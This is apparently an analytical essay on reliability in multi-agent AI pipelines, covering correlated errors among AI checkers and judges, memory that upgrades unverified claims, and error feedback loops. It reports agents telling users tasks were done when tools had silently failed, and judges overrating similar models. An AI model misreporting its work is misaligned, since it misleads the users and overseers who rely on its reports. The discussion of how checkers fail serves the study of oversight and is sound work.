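| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% / 0% | none | none | 100% / 57% | 1.8 | 64% |

When the marker is intact, approval by Llama-3.1-8B raises the chance that an action is safe from 50% to 90%. After the summariser and the memory compressor have processed the note, the same model's approval raises it only to 55%. A later reader cannot tell from the word "approved" which of these two situations applied.

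Most proposals in a working pipeline are probably safe, so even odds are pessimistic. Suppose instead that 95% of proposed actions are safe. Approval with the marker intact raises the probability that an action is safe to 99.4%, which cuts the risk from 5% to 0.6%. Approval after the chain raises that probability only to 95.9%, which leaves a risk of about 4%. An operator who sees that 96% of approved actions turn out well might credit the checker, although 95% would have turned out well without one.

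Refusals, by contrast, became more informative. With the marker intact, Llama-3.1-8B refused 57% of the safe actions and 95% of the risky ones, so a refusal was weak evidence of danger. After the chain, it refused none of the safe actions and 19% of the risky ones, so a refusal was very strong evidence of danger. The checker was still useful, but a memory that stores only completed actions would not record its refusals.

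The change could also look like an improvement to staff who had complained that the checker blocked more than half of their routine requests, because it would now block none.

These figures are rough because there were only 16 safe actions and the ratio of 8.6 has a small denominator. If the true rate for risky actions were 8% instead of 5%, the ratio would drop to about 5.4. Rates from Hu's two experiments are also not interchangeable, since Qwen2.5-7B approved 49.5% of the marked risky actions in the first and 4% in the second. But the collapse after the chain is much larger than these uncertainties.

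In the retailer's case, the checker approves the order if the forecast is correct, and also if the forecast is 30% too high but the budget can cover the cost. The approval is good evidence that the supplier is on the approved list. But because approval is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1), it provides no evidence about whether the shop needs 1,300 units.

### Adding more checkers

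Adding more checkers, a common remedy for a weak one, helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, that figure is 20%, and the second checker catches nothing the first missed. Real pairs fall somewhere in between.

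Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, make an ambitious case for redundancy in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system breaks a task into small steps, has several models attempt each step, groups the answers by meaning and takes the answer from the largest group. It starts with five attempts per step and can go up to 13 when the answers disagree.

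If each attempt is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, at least three of five go wrong in only about 0.12% of cases. Five cheap models would then beat a single better one with a 1% error rate. With 13 attempts, Patel and colleagues claim 3.4 defects per million, the target of the Six Sigma method in manufacturing. An appendix derives the defect figures from the probability formula, so they appear to be calculations and not counts of observed mistakes. (The formula actually gives about one per million for 13 attempts, which is better than the claim.)

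Everything rests on independence, and Patel and colleagues do consider what happens without it. In their model, a correlation of ρ means that in a fraction ρ of cases all the agents are right or wrong together, so that the error rate becomes:

(1 − ρ) × error rate under independence + ρ × error rate of one agent

Patel and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With that correlation and a 5% individual error rate, their equation gives about 4,000 defects per million, more than a thousand times the advertised figure. Voting is still a twelvefold improvement on a single agent, which would make 50,000. But they also state that the target can be met with a correlation of up to 0.99. This must be an algebra error, because at 0.99 their equation gives an error rate of about 5%, the same as for a single agent.

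Voting helps with random slips. Patel and colleagues give an example in which one agent added up an invoice column incorrectly, four others disagreed, and a larger vote confirmed the majority. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share, such as the retailer's false demand figure. Five agents that read a forecast of 1,300 would all approve the order, as would thirteen. Because the system asks for more attempts only when answers diverge, voting would stop at five, and the order would receive the least scrutiny available.

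The system also passes the winning answer to later steps as if it had been verified, even though agreement among agents that read the same input shows only that their answers are consistent.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered incorrectly, since two good models will agree on most questions by being right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, both models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. On a second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

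These gaps do not measure shared training alone, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and a few answer keys may be wrong. The cause hardly matters for a vote, since a second checker misled by the same tempting option still fails to catch the first one's mistake.

Models from the same company shared more errors with one another, and so did accurate models, even across companies and designs. Brand names are therefore a poor guide to whether models make errors independently. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

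In one study, models graded other models, and each judge overrated those less accurate than itself. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In a pipeline, the planner's most persistent errors are therefore likely to be the ones a similar checker would also make.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this preference for similar models more closely. They needed a measure of similarity that accuracy does not inflate. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be right or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure therefore subtracts the expected agreement:

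similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of zero means two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and higher scores mean their mistakes overlap more. Goel and colleagues counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounted for the probability each model gave to each option.

Nine judge models graded the free-form answers of 39 models, using only their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. Their actual accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the questions was 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51% for Llama. The pattern extended beyond relatives. After controlling for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The effect tended to be weaker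 for larger judges. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Those models are from 2024 or earlier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, brought the question up to date with judges that chose the better of two responses. They first tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. To express the cost, they used a standard formula:

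effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Even a unanimous vote of ten judges provided only about as much statistical evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time on a benchmark called RewardBench, far more often than the small models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the average judge alone.

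If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, the chance that both miss the same error is 0.04 + 0.16 × the correlation between their misses. For the correlations of 0.21 and 0.56, this gives 7.4% and 13%. At 0.56, the second checker catches about a third of the errors the first one misses, while the designer may have been counting on four fifths, the share it would catch if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, because judging which of two responses is better differs from approving an order, and strong models would miss fewer errors to begin with.

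The errors of frontier and small judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was correct 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, less often than that of the three frontier judges alone. The mixed group did best on a second benchmark, where the frontier judges had little advantage in accuracy. Independent errors are useful, but adding a weak checker can lower accuracy more than its independence raises it.

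Low average correlation among judges' votes does not prove safety. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the correct answers so that a group of judges with a shared weakness would fail together. The majority became less reliable, but the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. An operator who watched only the average correlation would have concluded that the judges had become more independent.

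A different kind of automated judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a separate class of product for scoring work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. This could be due to shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, or disagreement among the human raters, and the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

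Forecasting is closer to the retailer's task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were later known, and found correlations between the models' errors of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Some of the outcomes may also have appeared in the models' training data.

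All of these comparisons give every judge the same material, so they measure what judges have in common apart from their input. The retailer's checkers would also share their input. A second checker from another company, with unrelated training and no shared weaknesses, would still find that 1,300 is below 110% of 1,300, so both checkers would miss exactly the same errors. A much simpler checker that compared the order with the clerk's count at the door would be more useful than either, because it would have access to a fact that the forecast did not produce.

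### A supervising agent in a real shop

Project Vend put a supervising agent into a small but real business. In its first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, handled the inventory, set prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. It had no manager and did poorly financially.

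For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another agent named Seymour Cash, to put Claudius under more pressure to perform. Cash had a tool for setting objectives and key results, which companies commonly use as measurable targets. Cash was also a checker, because its job included approving strategies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

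According to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's report, the shop became profitable in the second phase, and weeks with negative margins largely stopped. But Cash's supervision was only one of several changes. Claudius now ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the business had expanded to New York and London, and the software had become more elaborate. We cannot tell what Cash's approvals contributed to the profit without a comparison in which Claudius had the new models and tools but no chief executive.

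Cash's role as manager also limits what its approval could show. A manager that sets a target is well placed to judge whether a strategy fits it. But to judge whether customers want the product, Cash would need evidence other than Claudius's description of the market. If both agents ran on closely related models, as seems likely, the results on similar judges give some reason to expect that Cash would find Claudius's mistakes plausible.

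A less prominent addition addressed the third question more directly. Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for creating payment links so that it could collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. Anthropic mentions this as protection against customers not paying. An advance payment also measures demand independently, because it comes from a customer and not from anything Claudius or Cash has written. It doesn't show that the price covers the cost, and few supermarkets could ask shoppers to pay a week ahead. But if the retailer had held advance payments for 1,000 units, its checker could have compared an order for 1,300 with something other than the forecast.

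## How a claim becomes a stored fact

A week after the retailer's first order, the planner retrieves the stored line "demand 1,300, order compliant, completed". It treats the demand figure as an established fact, although nobody has checked it against anything since.

### The memory cycle

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes how an agent uses and updates its memory with two equations:

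aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, the policy π, usually a language model, chooses the action a in round t based on the new input x, the agent's goals g, and whatever the retrieval step R returns from the memory M for that input. In the second equation, the update step U produces the memory for the next round by combining the old memory with the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment, and any reward signal r.

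Each equation uses the other's output, so the two form a feedback loop, and Du warns that one bad write can affect many later steps. Neither equation includes the true state of the world, which can affect the memory only through the input and the feedback. In the retailer's first week, the input is the faulty sales feed. The feedback is the supplier's receipt, which contains no information about demand, so nothing that goes into the update could reveal the error.

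To update its memory, an agent selects what to keep, shortens it and stores it. In a later round, it retrieves entries that look relevant and reuses them in a new decision. The retailer's pipeline kept a demand figure and an order status, left out the sales data behind them, and shortened the transaction to one line.

Information can be lost at several of these steps. In a hypothetical case from Du, an agent repeatedly summarizes its history, and the third summary no longer includes a user's early instruction never to call the production database directly. Retrieval can also lose information, because many systems store documents in pieces. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a piece can be retrieved without the context that identified its source. A search may also rank a weak source first merely because it matches the query.

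Some agents' memories don't separate evidence from inference. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that searches for documents, reasons about them, and stores every document it finds and every conclusion it draws in the same working memory. Unless the entries are labeled, the agent later has to work out from the wording which of them are guesses.

### How storage raises a claim's standing

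A claim's standing is the weight later agents give it and the range of decisions they use it in. New evidence can legitimately raise that standing, but storing the claim can also raise it without new evidence, in at least four ways.

| Change | Before storage | After storage |
|---|---|---|
| The source disappears | "The sales feed shows demand of 1,300" | "Demand was 1,300" |
| A guess becomes a fact | "Demand is probably about 1,300" | "Demand is 1,300" |
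| The scope widens | "Demand was 1,300 this week" | "Weekly demand is 1,300" |
| "Completed" becomes "correct" | "The order for 1,300 went through" | "1,300 was the right quantity" |

Widening a claim's scope is often reasonable, because a memory that never generalised would be much less useful. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects a date format three times and the memory condenses this to "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". But the condensed entry no longer shows how many corrections there were, or whether they all concerned the same client.

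Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 683 papers, argue that harmless information can become unsafe when storage makes it last longer, gives it more authority or widens its scope. They call such a change a promotion and propose a test with four requirements. The new role must be authorised, the conditions under which the information was valid must still hold, the agent must have kept any evidence against the claim, and later entries must remain traceable to their source. On this view, success at one task is evidence that a method was useful there, but it doesn't authorise the agent to use the method everywhere. The retailer's line fails at least the tracing requirement, because it doesn't mention the feed.

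*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies the survey draws on, measured promotion in ordinary conversation, without an attacker. It tested 16 models in two agent frameworks, with 1,600 tasks for each combination. In each task, a user makes a doubtful claim in a first chat, for instance that throwing belongings away is never the right way to tidy a room. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep any notes the agent wrote. In a new chat, the user asks three neutral questions, such as a request for a decluttering guide, and a judge model scores whether the answers rely on the claim.

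The reported rates are 38.8% for notes that gave the claim more authority than the user did, and 25.0% for notes that omitted the user as its source. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. For one model, the reported rate of raised authority (34.1%) is higher than the rate at which it saved claims (22.8%), so the two rates must have different denominators.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. An agent that finds a claim convincing may be more likely to save it and to repeat it, which would explain part of the gap. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task. Firmly instructing one model not to save such claims also lowered its reliance on them by about six points, although the instruction may have made the model more sceptical in general.

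Newer models did much better. In one framework, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But even the newest generation's answers relied on saved claims more often than unsaved ones, 40.8% of the time compared with 16.8%. Saving a claim also had an effect when the later questions came from a different domain. Answers then relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs with a saved note and 17.8% of runs without one.

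*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a claim's source. The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that could not authorise a later action, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then each condensed these histories into memories, using seven sets of instructions based largely on existing memory products.

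In 48 of the 49 combinations, the memories recorded at least some unauthorised claims as more authoritative than they were. For example, an assistant's suggestion was stored as the user's decision, or a third party's report as a fact about the user. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the memories left out 74.0% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their status intact and upgraded 17.8%, so about two thirds of the unauthorised claims that were stored had been upgraded.

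The upgrade then affected actions. When models received a stored claim without its source, they took the matching action in 50.3% of cases where the source did not permit it and 49.4% of cases where it did. They could not tell the two kinds of case apart because the stored texts no longer differed. Naming the source in the text reduced unauthorised actions, but only to 40.5%. This benchmark measures permission, not truth, and an unauthorised claim can be accurate. But the retailer's planner has the same difficulty when it reads a demand figure with no source.

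The last change in the table, from "completed" to "correct", can begin when a tool acknowledges a request. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models two similar tasks in a simulated calendar, task list or mail client, and changed a detail of the tool between the tasks. In one case, they renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old name used it again, even though the current tool description listed the new one. The calendar ignored the unknown field, created an event with no participants and returned "accepted". In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation available, agents with out-of-date experience told the user that the task was done.

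The researchers designed these services to accept faulty requests silently. Real interfaces can do the same. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five ignored fields they did not recognise. A memory that keeps every run the agent reports as done would store nearly all of these failures as successes.

### Learning from the agent's own output

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when agents learn from their own earlier work over more than a thousand tasks. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies types of network attack. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks, and the outputs it had produced for them, as examples to follow.

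Every agent started with 100 to 180 records. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding more:

- Fixed memory adds nothing.
- "Add all" stores every task and output.
- Coarse selection stores an output if a language model approves it. For EHRAgent, this was only the model's own signal that it had finished.
- Strict selection stores an output if it matches the known correct answer or, for driving, comes close enough. This stands in for a careful human reviewer.

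They also tested deleting records. One rule removed any record that the agent had used at least a few times if the tasks that used it had scored badly on average. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully, and two of its rows use this deletion rule.

| Memory policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add all | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
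| Coarse selection | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Coarse selection and deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Strict selection | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict selection and deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

For EHRAgent and AgentDriver, storing everything worked worse than keeping a fixed memory. Strict selection worked better than a fixed memory for all three agents, and adding deletion improved results further. However, deletion based on the coarse judgement lowered the CIC-IoT agent's score by more than seven points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a weak judge sometimes removes useful records.

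For EHRAgent, the coarse rule added about 1,780 records, selected by whether the run finished. The agent answered only about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly, so more than half of the added records must have been wrong. Surprisingly, accuracy was still nearly twice that of the fixed memory. Perhaps code that runs to the end is a helpful example even when its answer is wrong.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call experience-following, in which an agent's output resembles a stored output more closely when the new task is more similar to the stored one. Their main evidence is that the two similarities rise together over time. This is suggestive, but both are running averages and could rise together for other reasons as the memory grows.

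A second test, on AgentDriver, is more convincing. The agent retrieved the same past tasks, but with its own outputs replaced by correct ones. Its performance improved immediately, so errors in the examples had been hurting it. As the agent worked through more tasks, the performance gap between the two versions widened under "add all" and coarse selection but closed under strict selection.

The study used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and its follow-up tests used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are also dated. Xu and colleagues partly address this, because the much newer models they tested also copied earlier work. Records in their experiment went wrong in a different way, though. The agents' stored calls were correct when the agents made them and became wrong only when the tool changed.

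Strict selection requires knowing the right answer, which a retailer usually doesn't, though a benchmark provides it. The shop could do the equivalent by storing a demand figure only after comparing it with the clerk's count at the door. So the strict results show the value of an outside measurement at least as much as the value of being selective.

### False corroboration

Suppose the planner reuses the figure of 1,300 for two more weeks, and the memory stores a new entry each time. In the fourth week, a search for recent demand returns three matching entries that look like separate observations but all come from the same faulty reading. This is false corroboration, in which repetitions of one claim appear to confirm it.

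Counting copies of a report as independent evidence makes a claim seem more probable than it is. Suppose the odds that demand is 1,300 start at 1:1, and a report of 1,300 is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three, so one report gives 3:1, a probability of 75%, and three give 27:1, or 96%. Copies of the first report add no evidence, so the probability after three copies should still be 75%.

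Overcounting also makes the error harder to correct. Suppose a new, equally reliable report contradicts the claim, which divides the odds by three. A planner that had counted the original report once would return to even odds, while one that had counted it as three reports would still assign a 90% probability to the wrong figure.

Retrieval makes this situation more likely, because descendants of one claim tend to resemble one another and therefore match the same queries. But *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop that can produce descendants with quite different wording. In this loop, a faulty rule in memory shapes an agent's actions, and the agent later derives the same rule again from the records of those actions. Deleting the old rule does not remove the new one. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this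 account, though associations alone don't prove it.

Language models do not literally multiply odds, and none of these studies measured how much confidence an agent gains from copies. The nearest result comes from Mao and colleagues, who varied how users delivered claims. Building up a claim over several turns, instead of stating it all at once, raised later reliance on it by at most about four percentage points in either framework. The effect is small, and fragments within one chat are a weak substitute for separate entries over several weeks.

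To avoid overcounting, the planner has to count origins instead of entries. It can't do this from three lines that give only a number.

### What a memory must hold to correct mistakes

Agents perform much worse without memory. Du cites a benchmark of connected tasks across several sessions, where replacing an agent's active memory with a long conversation history cut completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. Wang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, with and without a memory of the agent's complete past runs and their outcomes. Memory raised the success rate in all nine comparisons, for example from 72.7% to 96.0% for Gemma-4-31B on simulated household tasks.

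The poor results of "add all" don't necessarily contradict this, because Xiong and colleagues compared it with a fixed set of correct examples, which is a harder standard than no memory. Their records also paired a task with an output but didn't include whether the output was right, so an agent that retrieves one can't tell whether to copy the output or avoid it.

When Wang and colleagues stored general rules derived from past runs in memory alongside the runs themselves, success was lower than with the runs alone in seven of the nine comparisons. Both exceptions involved Gemma-4-31B, so the problem may depend partly on how well a model writes and applies its rules.

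Failures are worth storing if they are labeled as failures. Wang and colleagues' own system can turn failed runs into advice about what to avoid, contrasting them with a successful run when one exists. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), on work that IBM is applying to its agent platform, also describes extracting lessons from failures and recoveries and storing each lesson with the conditions under which it applies. But *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents did not consistently learn from their own failures across the environments it tested.

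In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, when a tool's documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with no experience of the tool succeeded in 63% of tasks. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, and experience with an earlier version lowered it to 23%. Recording the version or date would at least give an agent a reason to check whether its experience still applied.

A stored outcome can correct a claim only if the memory keeps the claim with its source, the action that followed, and the conditions at the time. The outcome must be a measurement of what the claim was about. The memory must also link each entry to the later decisions that used it. The deletion rule in Xiong and colleagues' study depends on such a link because it evaluates each record by the results of the tasks that retrieved it.

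At the retailer, a sufficient entry might be: "Week 12: sales feed showed 1,300; ordered 1,300 on that basis; door count 1,000; 300 units left over." A planner that retrieves this entry can calculate that the feed was 30% too high and base the next order on the door count.

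## When the error fades, persists or grows

After engineers repair the retailer's sales feed, the planner still has a stored demand figure of 1,300, while true demand is 1,000. Whether and how quickly it corrects the error depends on how much weight it gives the stored figure and whether that figure has influenced the new evidence.

### The loop factor for the order

Let w be the weight the planner gives its stored estimate, which leaves 1 − w for new evidence:

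new estimate = w × stored estimate + (1 − w) × new evidence

If the stored estimate is too high by e, and a share c of that error reappears in the new evidence, the evidence shows 1,000 + c × e. Substituting this into the equation and subtracting the true 1,000 gives:

new error = (w + (1 − w)c) × e

The expression in brackets, the loop factor, equals 1 − (1 − w)(1 − c). As long as the planner gives new evidence some weight, c alone determines whether the error fades (c below 1), persists (c equal to 1) or grows (c above 1). The weight w affects only how fast the error fades or grows.

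Till sales give c = 0 because customers who want 1,000 units buy 1,000, whether the shop has ordered 1,300 or 1,200. With w = 0.8, the planner's next estimate is 0.8 × 1,300 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 1,240. After five rounds, about 98 units of the original 300-unit error remain.

Now suppose the retailer records shipments to the shop as demand. The planner orders 1,300 units, 1,300 arrive, and the record shows a demand of 1,300. This gives c = 1, because the whole error comes back as evidence. The planner compares 1,300 with 1,300 and changes nothing, so the error stays at 300 indefinitely. An error can persist even when no step amplifies it, if the pipeline copies it accurately.

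For c to exceed 1, some step has to enlarge the error. The retailer might expect growth to continue and order its estimate plus a fifth of any rise since last year, when demand was also 1,000. With an estimate of 1,300, it orders 1,360 units. If it records shipments as demand, the evidence is 360 too high, so c is 1.2 and the loop factor is 1.04.

The table starts from an error of 300 and uses w = 0.8 throughout.

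| c | Loop factor | Error after 5 rounds | Error after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 98 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 177 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 271 | 245 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 300 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 1.04 | 365 | 444 |

Giving the planner's memory less weight helps only if c is below 1. With w = 0.2, the factor drops to 0.2 if the planner uses till sales, and the error almost disappears in three rounds. The factor stays at 1 if c = 1 and rises to 1.16 if c = 1.2. In the last case, the error after ten rounds is about 1,320 instead of 444, because the planner gives more weight to evidence that its own orders have inflated.

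Till sales also leave out unmet demand. If the stored estimate is too low, say 700, and the shop has no other stock, the till can record only 700 sales, not the 300 customers who leave without buying. Till sales therefore give c = 0 for an overestimate but c = 1 for an underestimate.

When c is close to 1, small recurring errors also matter more. Suppose the evidence overstates demand by 30 units every week, in addition to any share of the old error. The planner's error then settles at 30 ÷ (1 − c), which is 30 units when c = 0 and 300 when c = 0.9, as large as the original double count.

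### Rules and ceilings

The checker's 110% rule doesn't change the loop factor as long as the order stays under the ceiling. With c = 1, every order equals the forecast and passes. With c = 1.2, the estimate after ten rounds is 1,444 and the order is 1,533, still below the ceiling of 1,588. The rule first blocks an order when the estimate passes 2,000, which takes about 31 rounds. Even if the planner then cuts its order to the ceiling, the estimate keeps growing, though more slowly, because the ceiling rises with it.

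A fixed budget ceiling stops the error from growing. If the budget never covers more than 1,500 units, shipments can't exceed 1,500, and the estimate settles there. But the retailer would still order 500 units too many every week, because the ceiling limits the error without causing the planner to reduce it.

### Where c and w come from in practice

In many systems c lies between the simple cases. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) describes a house-price model that learns partly from its own predictions, because its training data includes purchases it recommended. How much of an error returns depends on how closely people follow the estimate. In a related economic model, *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023), lower trust in the automated price weakens the loop. Sellers who fully understand the loop rely less on the estimate,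 which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

The weight w is harder to determine for an agent built on a language model, which doesn't compute a weighted average. It may also treat two claims in the same memory very differently. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. A new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot through later updates, despite repeated observations that the pot was empty. In effect, w was near 0 for one claim and near 1 for the other.

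The location later became wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen. The claim about the pot eventually dropped out of the memory, but, as *KEEPER* points out, omitting a claim does not correct it. This single example shows that w can vary within an update, but not how often it does.

When an agent does use fresh observations, the benefit can be large. *ADM-Planner* (2026) tested memory for robot planning in a simulator where objects moved between locations. In the hardest reported scenario, a planner that kept its initial memory succeeded in 62% of 100 runs, and one that added every new report succeeded in 97%. The planner was a fixed rule, so the difference comes from the memory, but a language model might not use the reports as consistently.

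An agent can also stop itself from getting new evidence. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent whose requests to a software service repeatedly time out. It stores "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. If the cause was a temporary limit on requests, the agent could find out only by trying again. Without new evidence, its belief depends entirely on the stored claim, and the loop factor is 1.

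### How a claim spreads between agents

The loop factor tracks the size of an error in one stored estimate, not how several agents come to accept the same claim. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model that process in *From Spark to Fire*, using equations similar to those used for epidemics.

The analysis tracks one false claim. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it. The probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t is sᵢ(t), and coverage, S(t), is the average of these probabilities over all agents. The system reaches false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds.

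The update equation is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

The first term is adoption left over from the previous round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim through forgetting, self-correction or outside checks. The second term is new adoption. The value aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise, and β is the probability that reading a message containing the claim leads an agent to adopt it. The product over j is the probability that none of the messages leads agent i to adopt the claim, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does.

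When few agents have adopted the claim, the equation is approximately linear, and the dominant growth factor per round is:

1 − δ + βρ(A)

A is the matrix of aᵢⱼ values, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The claim grows in this early phase if βρ(A) exceeds δ.

In a simple one-way chain from planner to executor to checker to memory, no signal remains after four steps, so A⁴ = 0, every eigenvalue is 0, and ρ = 0. If the planner also reads the memory, the chain becomes a ring, and every signal returns to its starting point after four steps. A⁴ is then the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue has absolute value 1, and ρ = 1.

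Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from experiments with five agents over five rounds, repeated 20 times for each arrangement. The table shows three arrangements. The values of ρ and the growth factors follow from the connections and fitted values they report.

| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ | Early growth factor | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 92% |
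| Hub exchanging messages with four others | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.46 | 98% |

The claim reached 92% of the agents in the chain even though the chain's factor is below 1. The factor describes what happens once a signal has had time to circulate, but in a chain the claim can pass through every agent once without circulating. A factor below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that an error will stay contained.

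### Closing the chain into a ring

If a four-step ring had the chain's fitted values, its early growth factor would be 0.995 + 0.92 × 1 = 1.915. This is only an illustration, because Xie and colleagues did not fit these values to a ring. Their chain, which they call the layered arrangement, had four connections, from agent 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, and none leading back.

Running their full equation with the return connection (the ring) and without it (the chain) shows the connection's effect. At the start, the planner has certainly adopted the claim and the other three components have not. Coverage rises from 25% to 48%, 71% and 93% over the first three rounds in both, because the claim has only just reached the memory by then. After the fourth round, coverage is 98.6% in the chain and 98.8% in the ring.

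The difference appears much later. In the chain, no other component feeds the claim back to the planner, so the planner's probability of holding it halves about every 138 rounds, and the claim eventually disappears from all four components. In the ring, the memory keeps restoring the claim, and coverage settles at 1 − δ/β, or about 99.5%. With these values, closing the loop hardly changes how fast the error spreads, but it keeps the error from disappearing.

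The growth factor of 1.915 can't last beyond the first round, because the term 1 − sᵢ shrinks as agents adopt the claim. This saturation limits how many agents hold the claim, but it doesn't limit the size of the error. In the retailer's pipeline, all four components may already treat demand as 1,300, so the claim can't spread further, but c and w still determine whether next month's figure is 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500.

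### How far to trust the fitted values

The agents in the fitting experiment spread a meaningless random codeword, and Xie and colleagues counted an agent as having adopted it when its output contained the exact string. This measure is unambiguous, but an agent may repeat a codeword more readily than it accepts a false sales figure. Each arrangement produced only 100 outputs per round, too few to distinguish a δ of 0.005 from zero.

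The fit also gives every agent the same starting value, the average coverage in the first recorded round. The first agent in the chain reads no other agent, so its value in the model can only fall. If the starting average had been one agent in five, overall coverage could never have passed 84%. The model closely matched the observed 92%, so the codeword must already have spread well beyond one agent when the fitted period began. The β value of 0.92 was therefore estimated mostly from the later part of the spread.

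Xie and colleagues also fitted the same equation to logs of simulated attacks that used meaningful false claims. The mean squared error was 0.029, which means the equation was typically off by about 17 percentage points. They describe their threshold measure as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

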